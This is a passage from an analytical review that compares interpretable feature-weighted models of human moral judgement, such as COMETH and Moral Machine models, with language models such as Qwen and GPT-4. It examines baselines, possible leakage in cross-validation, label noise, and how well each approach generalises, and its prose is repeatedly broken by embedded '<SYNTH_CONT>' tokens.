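| Illegal protest | 0.62 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Lying to support someone | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.59 | +0.15 |

The difference for protest is four scenarios out of fifty, which could easily be chance. The overall difference of 15 points is less likely to be chance, because with 300 scenarios its standard error is only about 4 points.

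However, that standard error treats the six actions as fixed. For judging whether COMETH would also win on other actions, there are only six data points, one for each action, and they vary so much that the standard error of their average is about 14 points. A study of six other actions could easily find no advantage for COMETH, or an advantage for the language model.

Euthanasia alone contributes more than half of the overall difference, and without it COMETH leads by 7 points. Qwen scored 0.15 on euthanasia, well below the score of about a third expected from random guessing among three answers. To score that low, Qwen must have disagreed with the participants fairly consistently, for instance by answering Neutral wherever most of them answered Support. A few labelled examples could probably correct a consistent disagreement, but the direct method doesn't use any.

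### An uneven contest

COMETH is trained on the other scenarios for the same action before it predicts the verdict on a scenario. Those 48 training scenarios, with about seventeen judges each, provide roughly 800 human answers. The language models make their predictions without these answers.

The language models also have a different task, which under all five wordings is to give their own moral judgement. None of the wordings mentions the participants or what most people would say. A model trained not to take sides on euthanasia may answer Neutral even if it could predict that most participants would support the doctor. The direct score therefore measures whether the model's own verdicts agree with the majority's. This is a reasonable way to check whether a model's values match people's, but it doesn't test how well the model can predict their judgements.

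Several other methods could use the same human answers as COMETH:

- Few-shot prompting puts some of the training scenarios and their majority labels into the prompt, so that the language model can pick up the pattern.
- Fine-tuning continues the language model's training on those scenarios and labels, although 48 examples per action is very few.
- Regression on embeddings learns a weight for each number in a scenario's embedding. This would show how much accuracy COMETH gains or loses by using named features.

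The paper reports none of them. Regression on embeddings would have been easy to add, since COMETH already uses embeddings to sort scenarios by action. Embeddings also seem to work well on this dataset, judging by one of the paper's ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace part of a system to see what it contributes. When the researchers skipped the language model's rephrasing and clustered embeddings of the original scenarios, the groups matched the six actions almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.976, compared with 0.90 at best with rephrasing. They warn that their scenarios have unusually uniform wording, so this may not hold elsewhere. The ablation also tested only how well embeddings identify the action, and they might be worse at capturing the circumstances that affect people's verdicts.

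The comparison also doesn't show how a stronger language model would have done. All three language models tested are small or fairly small open models, well behind the strongest ones available when the paper first appeared. Even Qwen 80B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

### Always guessing the same answer

A much simpler baseline always predicts the most common label for each action. It ignores the circumstances, so a model of moral context ought to beat it. Morlat and colleagues don't report the baseline's score, but their other results put a lower limit on it.

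With three possible labels and fifty scenarios, one label must apply to at least seventeen scenarios, so the baseline scores at least 0.34 on every action. The minimum is higher for euthanasia, stealing and protest. In another ablation, the researchers used K-means to group scenarios by their human judgements, and these three actions had only two groups each. The most common verdict in a scenario's group matched the scenario's own majority label for 94% of the euthanasia scenarios, or 47 of the 50. Two groups can give at most two labels, so one label must apply to at least 24 of those 47 scenarios, and the baseline scores at least 0.48 on euthanasia. The same reasoning gives at least 0.42 for stealing and 0.48 for protest.

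| Action | Constant guess, at least | COMETH, average of nine results |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Stealing | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Euthanasia | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Illegal protest | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Lying to support someone | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.59 |

On protest and both kinds of lying, COMETH does no better than the lowest score that always guessing the most common label could get. This assumes that the guesser knows the most common label in advance, and one who had to learn it from the other 48 scenarios might do a little worse if two labels were almost tied. For these three actions, there is no sign that COMETH's features helped it predict verdicts.

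COMETH may well have learned something useful about the other three, but it is hard to know how much, because a constant guess could score far above the lower limit. If people supported 80% of the killings to protect, for example, a constant guess would score 0.80, not far below COMETH's 0.89. The true figure may be lower, because Qwen alone scored exactly 0.54 on this action with all five wordings, as it would if it gave every scenario the same answer. In that case a constant guess would score 0.54, and COMETH would be well ahead. The researchers could settle this by publishing the number of scenarios with each label.

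### Did the human judgements leak into the features?

COMETH's scores come from cross-validation in 25 rounds, each holding out two of an action's fifty scenarios. The test is fair only if the judgements of the held-out scenarios don't influence anything the model uses to predict them.

In COMETH, the held-out judgements could affect the feature-weighted model before its weights are trained, because the language model names the features after seeing the scenarios sorted by their judgements. If the researchers sorted the scenarios and named the features only once, using all fifty scenarios, the held-out judgements helped determine the contexts and features. The paper doesn't say that they repeated these steps for each of the 25 splits. Doing so would have taken 1,350 rounds of feature naming instead of 54, and they would probably have mentioned that. They refer to a public repository, but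 it doesn't turn up in searches, so outsiders can't easily check the code.

One of the features for stealing, "Bicycle for transport", can illustrate how a held-out judgement may influence the choice of the feature used to predict it. Suppose that three of the fifty thefts involve a bicycle and that all three are in the same context by chance. The language model looks for things that set this context apart, so it names the bicycle as a feature. When one of the three thefts is held out, the feature-weighted model learns from the other two that bicycles go with this context, and it predicts the third correctly. But if people had judged the third theft differently, it would have been in another context, and the language model would have been less likely to name the bicycle.

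A feature such as "Toys from peers" may describe only one scenario. It should then be useless in cross-validation, because when that scenario is held out, the model has no examples from which to learn which context the feature indicates. But if the model calculates its context profiles (the frequencies of each feature in each context) from all fifty scenarios, the feature would appear only in the correct context's profile. The paper says that a profile covers all the scenarios in a context, but doesn't specify whether this includes the held-out ones.

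An earlier benchmark makes this detail more important. Morlat and colleagues compared COMETH's feature model with three standard classifiers on a different set of fifty thefts, with features that GPT-4 extracted and evaluated. The task was to predict the context, not the verdict:

| Model | Correct contexts |
|---|---|
| COMETH's feature model | 82% |
| Support vector machine | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 46% |
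| Random forest | 40% |

All four presumably used the same features, so a leak into the features would help all of them and wouldn't explain the gap. The gap between COMETH's model and logistic regression is surprising because both seem to score each context by adding up contributions from the features, and logistic regression places no restrictions on those contributions.

Logistic regression may do worse because of that freedom. With 25 features and five contexts, it has to learn 125 weights from just 48 scenarios. COMETH's model learns 25 weights, one for each feature, and gets the rest of its information from the context profiles. A less favourable explanation is that the profiles included the held-out scenarios, which would help only COMETH's model. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

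Shuffling the judgements would be a good test for both kinds of leak. The researchers would give each scenario the judgements of another scenario chosen at random, so that its circumstances were unrelated to its verdict, and then rerun the whole pipeline. Without a leak, COMETH should do no better than guessing. Any better score would roughly indicate the size of the leak.

### Features written by hand

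Another ablation in the paper offers some evidence against a serious leak. Morlat and colleagues ran COMETH with features they wrote by hand, and the average alignment rate was again 0.59. They don't say whether they had seen the judgements when they wrote the features. Even if they hadn't, this ablation would remove only a possible leak through the features, because the contexts still came from the human judgements.

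The equal averages also hide large differences between actions:

| Action | Handwritten features | Features named by language models | Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal protest | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Euthanasia | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Stealing | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Killing to protect | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Lying to support someone | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
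| Average | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

With either set of features, COMETH beats Qwen on euthanasia and stealing but loses on both kinds of lying. It wins on protest only when the features are handwritten, and on killing to protect only when they come from a language model.

The result for killing to protect is the most suspicious. With two of the prompts, Mistral's features gave an alignment rate of 0.94. The model gets the same score for this action when each scenario's context is taken from the human judgements, so the features seem to have lost almost nothing. The handwritten features scored less than half that. Mistral's features may capture circumstances that the researchers overlooked, or they may fit these particular fifty scenarios because Mistral had been exposed to people's judgements of them.

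A score close to the maximum doesn't prove a leak, though. The handwritten features reached 0.94 on protest, where knowing the contexts gives 0.98. If the researchers wrote them without consulting the judgements, then features can work very well for at least some actions without a leak. The language models failed to find features that worked this well for protest.

With handwritten features, COMETH chose the correct context for only 8% of lies told out of self-interest, while random guessing among the five contexts would get about 20%. Cross-validation can produce scores below chance when the features carry little information. The model then tends to choose whichever context is most common among the training scenarios. Holding out a scenario makes its own context slightly less common, so if the contexts have similar numbers of scenarios, the model tends to choose one of the others. This may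 explain the 8%. If so, the handwritten features carry almost no information about how people judge selfish lies.

### Weights and contexts

The researchers also tested COMETH without learned weights, presumably by weighting every feature equally. Some of this version's scores were as low as 0.08, whereas no score with learned weights was below 0.20. This suggests that learning the weights helps, at least on the harder actions.

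The comparison with K-means concerns the earlier step of sorting scenarios into contexts. The alignment rate means something different here, because a scenario's human judgements have already determined its group. It measures how often the group's most common verdict matches the scenario's own majority label. COMETH's contexts and the K-means groups both average 90%, though K-means uses only 16 groups across the six actions and COMETH uses 32.

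Morlat and colleagues accept that their method has no advantage in alignment here, but they prefer it because its contexts are finer and more stable. K-means often grouped scenarios that 40% of people considered immoral with scenarios that 80% did, and its groups changed with the random starting point. These are good reasons if the aim is to describe how opinions vary. Larger groups might work better for predicting majority labels, since the feature model would have more examples of each. The paper compares only the groupings, so it doesn't show whether K-means groups would be easier to predict from features.

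The 90% is roughly what COMETH would score if its features always identified the right context, so about ten percentage points of its error come from the contexts themselves and about thirty more from the features. For lying out of self-interest, the score falls from 92% with known contexts to 31% with predicted ones. For lying to support someone, the contexts also cause some of the errors, because even a perfect choice of context would match only 78% of the majority labels.

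### Seventeen judges per scenario

Some of the remaining errors arise because few people judged each scenario. Even a scenario whose true shares exactly match those of C1, the farmer's context, will miss the 0.12 threshold for joining C1 about one time in six.

A standard approximation gives a rough figure for other contexts and other numbers of judges. Suppose that $n$ people judge a scenario independently, and that the chance of each answer is exactly the context's share for that answer. Then $2n$ times the divergence roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that the divergence exceeds a threshold $d$ is

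$$P(D_{KL} > d) \approx e^{-nd}$$

With seventeen judges and a threshold of 0.12, this is $e^{-2.04}$, or about 13%. The exact figure for C1 is higher because the approximation is less accurate when one answer is rare. If COMETH's code uses base-2 logarithms, the approximate figure rises to 24%.

At an error rate of 13%, about 39 of the 300 scenarios would fail to fit their own context, although the merging step would correct some of these errors. The real rate could be higher, since COMETH estimates each context's shares from the same noisy data. Reducing the rate to 1% would take about 38 judges per scenario.

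The majority labels are noisy too. If a scenario's true shares were those of C1 (59% Support, 33% Neutral and 8% Blame), another answer would beat Support in about 11% of samples of seventeen people and tie with it for first place in another 5%. Even a model given the true shares would therefore miss a fair number of such labels, and so would a language model that judged the scenarios directly. Surveying more people per scenario might improve COMETH's score more than the language models', because noise in the labels limits both methods but noise in the contexts affects only COMETH.

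## Does transparency cost accuracy in other studies?

COMETH's lead over Qwen is uncertain, but it goes against a common belief in machine learning that a model people can read must be less accurate than one they can't. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this supposed trade-off with a graph in a 2016 call for research proposals. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the graph has no numbers on its axes and shows no actual data.

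### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a model they can understand rather than a black box with a separate explanation. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

One of her reasons is that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that reproduced everything the black box computes could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that almost always agrees can be wrong about which features the black box uses. For example, models that predict reoffending mostly use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate model that used race could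 therefore imitate such a model's predictions quite well, even if the original never used race.

She also denies that black boxes are usually more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. The CORELS algorithm produced an alternative with three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the three-rule model have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

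The COMPAS comparison doesn't test a complex model against a simple one, because COMPAS isn't a complicated machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison does show that secrecy and a long questionnaire didn't improve accuracy. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable model that added up contributions from each feature predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did.

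Rudin also offers a hypothesis for why this might happen often. When a dataset is limited, many different models fit it almost equally well. If that set of models, which she calls a Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably includes one that people can read. This implies that a readable model that fits almost as well as the best one should be harder to find as the dataset grows, because more data rule out more models.

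Her claim about accuracy has a limit, which she states herself: it applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features. A credit record comes as columns such as the number of late payments, so somebody has already done most of the work of describing the case. With images and sound recordings, which start as raw pixels and sound files, she agrees that the choice of algorithm matters more. (She does describe a readable network for images, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos, and which is about as accurate as ordinary networks.)

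A moral scenario written in ordinary language is more like the photo than the credit record, because someone or something has to turn the text into features. The model can't use any circumstance the features omit. Mistakes in the features matter too. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries in a COMPAS questionnaire are wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. At the same rate, a language model that marked 25 features, as COMETH's did for stealing, would make at least one mistake in about 22% of scenarios.

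Rudin also warns that researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and competing methods carelessly, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small differences. Her warning is about complex models, but researchers who promote readable models have the same incentive.

### Dilemmas that are already features

The Moral Machine survey meets Rudin's conditions almost perfectly. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car that must either stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice kills someone. The possible victims are of twenty types, such as a girl, a male doctor or a dog, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Each dilemma is therefore already a list of named features, with no text to interpret. The survey collected about forty million decisions.

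*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a feature-weighted model for these dilemmas. The model describes each character by more general features, so a female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of everyone who survives, and the logistic function turns the difference in value between the two outcomes into a probability of swerving.

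The researchers also gave each respondent a separate set of weights. A respondent judged thirteen dilemmas in a session, and the researchers used eight for training and five for testing. Eight answers are far too few to determine about eighteen weights, so the model treats a person's weights as variations on a group's average weights and learns which weights tend to vary together. If people who put a high weight on infants usually put a high weight on pregnant women, a few answers about infants also help to predict answers about pregnancy.

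Kim and colleagues tested this on groups of 4 to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 respondents who had made 130,000 decisions. Larger groups gave higher accuracy on the five remaining dilemmas, and the full model did better than versions that left out personal weights or the group. The model's probabilities also matched how hard people found the dilemmas, since in 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents took longer when the predicted probability was close to 0.5.

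This study shows that an interpretable model can become more accurate while staying interpretable. Because it compared only feature-weighted models, it can't show how much accuracy a black box would have added.

### Using a neural network to find missing features

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared the accuracy of a simple model and a neural network on 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The simple model had 22 weights: one for each type of character, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving, and a penalty for a side that is crossing illegally. The neural network received the same information and had more than three thousand parameters.

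After training on 80% of the decisions, the simple, readable model initially predicted 75.6% of the rest correctly, and the network predicted 76.8%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is about 36,500 of the three million test decisions, so it isn't due to chance.

In a preliminary version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network outperformed the simple models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. COMETH's survey has about 5,000 judgements, so a network trained only on those would probably be less accurate than a feature-weighted model. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model like Qwen, which has already been trained on enormous amounts of text.

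Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to improve the simple model. The obvious way to find a model's faults is to look for the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, but in a large dataset many of those cases are flukes. Suppose that $y$ is the recorded share of people who chose an option, $f$ is the true share, and $g$ is the simple model's prediction. If the recorded share is the true share plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

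$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

Only the first term on the right can reveal a fault in the model. With millions of dilemmas, some will have very large noise, and these end up at the top of the list.

The largest prediction error in the Moral Machine data came from a dilemma in which a car is heading toward a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people let the four humans die, whereas the simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas the share was never above 25.5%, so this result was probably recorded incorrectly, and adding a feature to explain it would have made the model worse.

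The researchers therefore looked for the dilemmas where the simple model disagreed most with the network. The network learns from all the dilemmas together, so one strange result has little effect on it. In one example from the preliminary version, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The network predicted that 80% of people would save the woman, close to the actual 78%. The simple model predicted only 41%, because it penalised her side both for crossing illegally and for requiring the car to swerve.

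Raising the weights for all humans would fix this case but cause errors elsewhere, because each additional person would then count for more in choices between larger and smaller groups. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a feature that applies only when the choice is between humans and animals. They also added features for contrasts such as old against young, and later for combinations of circumstances.

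| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds of new features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice | 80.4% |

The last row estimates the highest possible accuracy. If 70% of people swerve in a dilemma, a model given only the dilemma can predict at most 70% of their choices. The real limit is probably below 80.4%, because the researchers made and tested the predictions on the same decisions, so a dilemma that only one person judged counts as perfectly predicted.

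The readable model closed its accuracy gap with the network, even with enough data for the network to perform well. It also led to new findings about people. The model's errors suggested that people don't extend their preference for humans over animals to criminals. In a new, preregistered experiment, participants saved a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people over a dog. Another experiment largely confirmed that people excuse children who cross illegally unless an adult is with them.

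The researchers had to spend time examining the disagreements by hand over four rounds. The model also lost some of its simplicity, because in the final version the effect of illegal crossing depends on who is crossing and where the car is heading. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes. She objects to relying on them for the decision, but thinks they can help researchers find out how accurate a readable model ought to be.

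### A small transformer

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, tried a different compromise. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 104,000 parameters so that they could study its parts in detail. They used 5.4 million Moral Machine decisions and set aside for testing the 1.7 million dilemmas that occurred only once. The transformer predicted 77.1% of these correctly.

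Goel and colleagues chose a network that reached 77.1% over a larger version that reached 77.5%, giving up 0.4 percentage points of accuracy because the smaller network was easier to analyse. They didn't test a feature-weighted model on the same decisions. Agrawal and colleagues reached 76.8% with readable weights, but they used a different selection from the survey, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly.

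The transformer is also less readable because its parameters don't correspond to named features. The researchers had to infer what it had learned from its behaviour. For instance, they had it choose between pairs of characters and used its choices to derive a weight for each character. They then added up the weights on each side of real dilemmas. The transformer chose the side with the higher total about 92% of the time, compared with a baseline of 78% from always picking the more common answer.

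This is a good approximation, but it is also what Rudin warns about. The weighted sum points to the wrong side in the other 8% of dilemmas, and a person who saw only the sum would not know which ones.

### GPT-4 as a reader of features

For written scenarios, a language model can supply the features that the Moral Machine provides ready-made. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) tested this on MoralExceptQA, the dataset that Jin and colleagues compiled from their studies of rule-breaking. Its 148 scenarios cover rules against cutting in line, cannonballing and damaging other people's property. In the property scenarios, a stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's house, such as breaking all its windows.

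Kwon and colleagues compared three hybrids in which GPT-4 reads the scenario and gives each feature a value, and a simpler model makes the prediction.

- **GPT-4's own features.** GPT-4 sees all the scenarios for one rule and lists the information that matters, such as whether someone is threatening Hank's son. It chooses a format for each item, for example 1 or 0, and then gives values for each scenario in a separate conversation. A linear regression learns the weights from people's judgements.
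- **Published features.** The features come from earlier psychology experiments. For the pool, they include whether the splash will ruin the art and how much the child needed to jump. GPT-4 gives the values, and a regression again learns the weights.
- **Published features and a published model.** GPT-4's values go into a model that psychologists had already proposed for the rule. No such model existed for the pool, so the researchers used a regression there.

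The published model for property damage has the same form as the doctor example:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\text{offer}\,-\,\beta\,\cdot\,\text{cost})}}$$

Here "offer" is what the stranger pays and "cost" is the money needed to reverse the damage. $\beta$ sets how heavily the cost counts against the offer, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probability changes with the two amounts. With invented values of 2 for $\beta$ and 0.002 for $\gamma$, an offer of $1,000 and a cost of $200 give a probability of 0.77 that a person finds the act acceptable. If the cost is $800, the probability drops to 0.23.

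F1 combines precision (the share of cases labelled acceptable that really are) and recall (the share of acceptable cases that the model finds). The mean error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the share of people who approved.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
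| Published features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Published features, published model | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| People's feature values, published model | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

GPT-4 and the hybrids perform almost equally well on labels. GPT-4's F1 varied by about 4 points across four wordings of the question, and its average differs from each hybrid's F1 by less than that. Its accuracy is slightly higher than theirs.

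Kwon and colleagues emphasise that the hybrids improved on the previous best F1 by almost 20 points. InstructGPT, an older language model, had set that previous best of 64.5 with a special prompt. GPT-4 alone scores nearly 19 points higher than InstructGPT did, so most of the improvement came from using a newer language model.

### Equal labels and unequal errors

The hybrids' errors, however, are only about a third of GPT-4's. This is possible because, as with the farmer, a model can get the label right but estimate the share poorly. In Jin's examples, 88% of people allowed the diabetic customer to break the rule, 32% allowed the small child and 5% allowed the traveller. A model that predicts 1, 0 and 0, meaning yes, no and no, gets all three labels right, with errors of 0.12, 0.32 and 0.05, an average of 0.16. A model that predicts 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10 gets the same labels right, but its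 average error is 0.07.

GPT-4 seems to have given mostly all-or-nothing answers. Its cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was 3.92, while the hybrids scored between 0.55 and 0.57. GPT-4 was a good source of labels, but its answers were worse as probabilities than answering 0.5 to every scenario, which would score 0.69.

Like COMETH's, this comparison is uneven because only the regressions were fitted to people's answers. Asking GPT-4 what percentage of people would approve, or adjusting its answers with a few known cases, might remove much of the difference, but Kwon and colleagues report neither.

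They also don't say in the main text whether they tested the regressions on scenarios that they had left out of the fitting. If they didn't, the hybrids' scores are too good, because a regression partly fits the noise in the cases it learns from. A standard approximation gives the size of this effect. With $n$ scenarios and $k$ fitted weights, the error on new cases is larger than the error on the fitted ones by a factor of about

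$$\sqrt{\frac{n+k}{n-k}}$$

Each rule averages about 49 scenarios. An error of 0.10 would rise to 0.12 on new cases with nine weights per rule, and to 0.15 with twenty. Both are far below GPT-4's 0.29, so the hybrids would probably still have a lower mean error in a proper test. On labels, the hybrids only tie with GPT-4, so a small loss of accuracy on new cases would put them behind.

(The hybrids' accuracies also raise a question about the data. They equal 105 and 106 correct answers out of 126, and no whole number of correct answers out of 148 would produce them. The scores therefore seem to omit 22 scenarios, and the main text gives no reason.)

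### Reasoning first made GPT-4 worse

Kwon and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to reason before answering. They used MoralCoT, a series of questions that Jin and colleagues based on theories of moral psychology. MoralCoT had raised InstructGPT's F1 from 53.9 to 64.5, but it lowered GPT-4's from 83.2 to 67.0. Another chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-4's F1 to 77.1.

In this experiment, the language model lost accuracy when it had to show its reasoning, while the feature-weighted models lost almost none. Using theory doesn't seem to have caused the loss, since the second and third hybrids also used features from moral psychology and scored 84.3. Their regressions learned from people how much each consideration matters, whereas in MoralCoT GPT-4 had to weigh the considerations itself. This difference could plausibly explain the loss, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The questions might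 also have distracted GPT-4 from circumstances it would otherwise have considered.

### Feature values that were too accurate

The best results in the table came from people's own estimates of the features. Replacing GPT-4's values with these estimates raised the published models' accuracy from 84.1% to 88.1%, or about five more scenarios predicted correctly. But GPT-4's values were at least as accurate. Its estimates of the cost of repairing damage were close to the true figures, while people often guessed too high.

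In the property formula, a correct cost estimate can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the damage costs $200 but people imagine it costs $400. With the invented parameters used earlier, their approval will be 0.60. If GPT-4 enters the correct $200, the formula predicts 0.77, which is wrong because people judged the act by the cost they imagined.

A second experiment found the same problem in a different kind of moral judgement. Psychologists have proposed that when no rule covers an act, people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. In the test scenario, people who fish want to switch to a more powerful hook. One person with the new hook does little harm, but if too many switch, the fish die out. The model compares how well off everyone is if nobody switches, $U(0)$, with how well off they are if all $n$ interested people do:

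$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau(U(0)-U(n))+\beta}}$$

$\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants that adjust the model to people's answers. A bigger loss makes the exponent larger and the act less acceptable.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 50% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4's values in the model | 100% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| People's values in the model | 100% | 0.06 | 0.96 |

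Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 alone was "completely unresponsive" to the relevant features, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.66. Still, the hybrid clearly did much better here than GPT-4 alone, and unlike in the first experiment, the labels improved too.

Again, people's estimates worked better than GPT-4's more exact ones. GPT-4 reported no loss until the number of people with the new hook passed the point where the fish die out, as the scenario implied. People's estimates began to fall before that point. People may have allowed for a margin of error, or for the chance that someone else would switch. Kwon and colleagues don't know which, and regard this as a gap in psychologists' understanding of people. A practical remedy would be to ask the language model what value most people would guess, or to learn a correction from a sample of human estimates.

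This problem is easy to see in a hybrid because the intermediate values are visible. If GPT-4 had based its own verdict on an exact cost of $200, nobody could have found the mismatch from the verdict alone.

### Newer language models

Kwon and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which much stronger models have since replaced, so their near tie applies only to that model. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published experiments with models from the same period (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2) and found that the models' agreement with people varied a lot between experiments.

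More recent results suggest that language models have become good at predicting majority labels. The strongest models in Machidon and colleagues' study matched the majority label about as often as people agreed with one another. Goel and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 language models on Moral Machine dilemmas and found that the larger models were closer to people's overall preferences. An interpretable model therefore has little room to do better on such labels.

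Predicting the share of people who hold each view has been harder. Russo and colleagues found a gap of 25 percentage points for the best single models, not much smaller than GPT-4's 29 on MoralExceptQA, although the scenarios differ too much for a strict comparison. Kwon's hybrids had their clearest advantage on this task. A newer language model could narrow that advantage by giving better probabilities, but it could also improve the hybrids by estimating the features more reliably, provided that its estimates match people's.

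## Which approach copes better with new cases and new wording?

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on cases that resembled their training data. In practice, cases can differ from that data in at least four ways, and a model that handles one kind of difference may fail at another.

- **A new scenario of a known action.** A model trained on thefts has to predict the verdict on another theft.
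- **A new action.** The same model has to deal with a broken promise.
- **New wording.** The facts stay the same, but someone else tells the story.
- **A new population of judges.** The model learned from Spanish and French participants and has to predict what people in Japan would say.

COMETH's cross-validation tests only new scenarios involving the six actions in the training data. The test dilemmas in the Moral Machine studies likewise combine the same twenty types of character as the training dilemmas. Neither result shows how a feature-weighted model would handle a new action, new wording or new judges.

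### A theft with none of the learned features

Even a new scenario of a known action can defeat a fixed list of features. Suppose a model of theft has three features and two moral contexts, with these invented frequencies:

| Feature | Context A (mostly Support) | Context B (mostly Blame) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Food for family | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Personal gain | 0.10 | 0.70 |

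A well-off woman steals a dog from an owner who beats it. None of the three features is present, so the model has only absences to go on. With the simplest scoring function that fits COMETH's description, and every weight set to 1, each absent feature adds the logarithm of one minus its frequency:

$$s_A = \ln 0.20 + \ln 0.40 + \ln 0.90 \approx -2.63$$
$$s_B = \ln 0.90 + \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.30 \approx -1.36$$

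The softmax gives context B a probability of 0.78, so the model predicts Blame. The lack of personal gain counts in the woman's favour, but this is outweighed by the fact that she was neither poor nor feeding a family. If a rich teenager took an urn with a stranger's ashes from a parked car as a prank, the theft would have the same three zeros and get the same 0.78, although people would probably judge it much more harshly.

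A language model still takes the text itself as input. It can respond to the beaten dog and the ashes because it learned from a great deal of writing about cruelty and grief, though its responses may differ from people's.

A program could easily detect a row of zeros and decline to answer. COMETH always answers, though Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that an option to abstain would suit ambiguous judgements better. Abstaining on rows of zeros wouldn't help with the patient whose relatives pressured him into asking to die, because that case has a 1 for consent and so looks like an ordinary one.

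### New actions

COMETH has no step for recognising a new kind of action, so it would put a broken promise in one of its six existing groups, perhaps one of the two for lying, and then check it for the features of lies. Handling promises properly would take a new survey with new scenarios, which at the scale of the original means fifty scenarios and about 840 judgements.

A language model can give an answer without a survey. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, gave GPT-3.5 sixteen rated examples and had it rate 464 other scenarios from five published studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion. This tests new scenarios across many actions, though it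 is hard to know which were new to a model trained on much of the internet. The researchers checked for memorised scenarios.

They also suggest that the task may have been easy because moral judgements often depend on whether someone acted intentionally, caused damage and hurt a vulnerable victim, which language models may detect without much trouble. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

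### Similar words, different facts

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the high correlation came from familiar phrasing. They took thirty of the scenarios and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the revised versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

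| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* → *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
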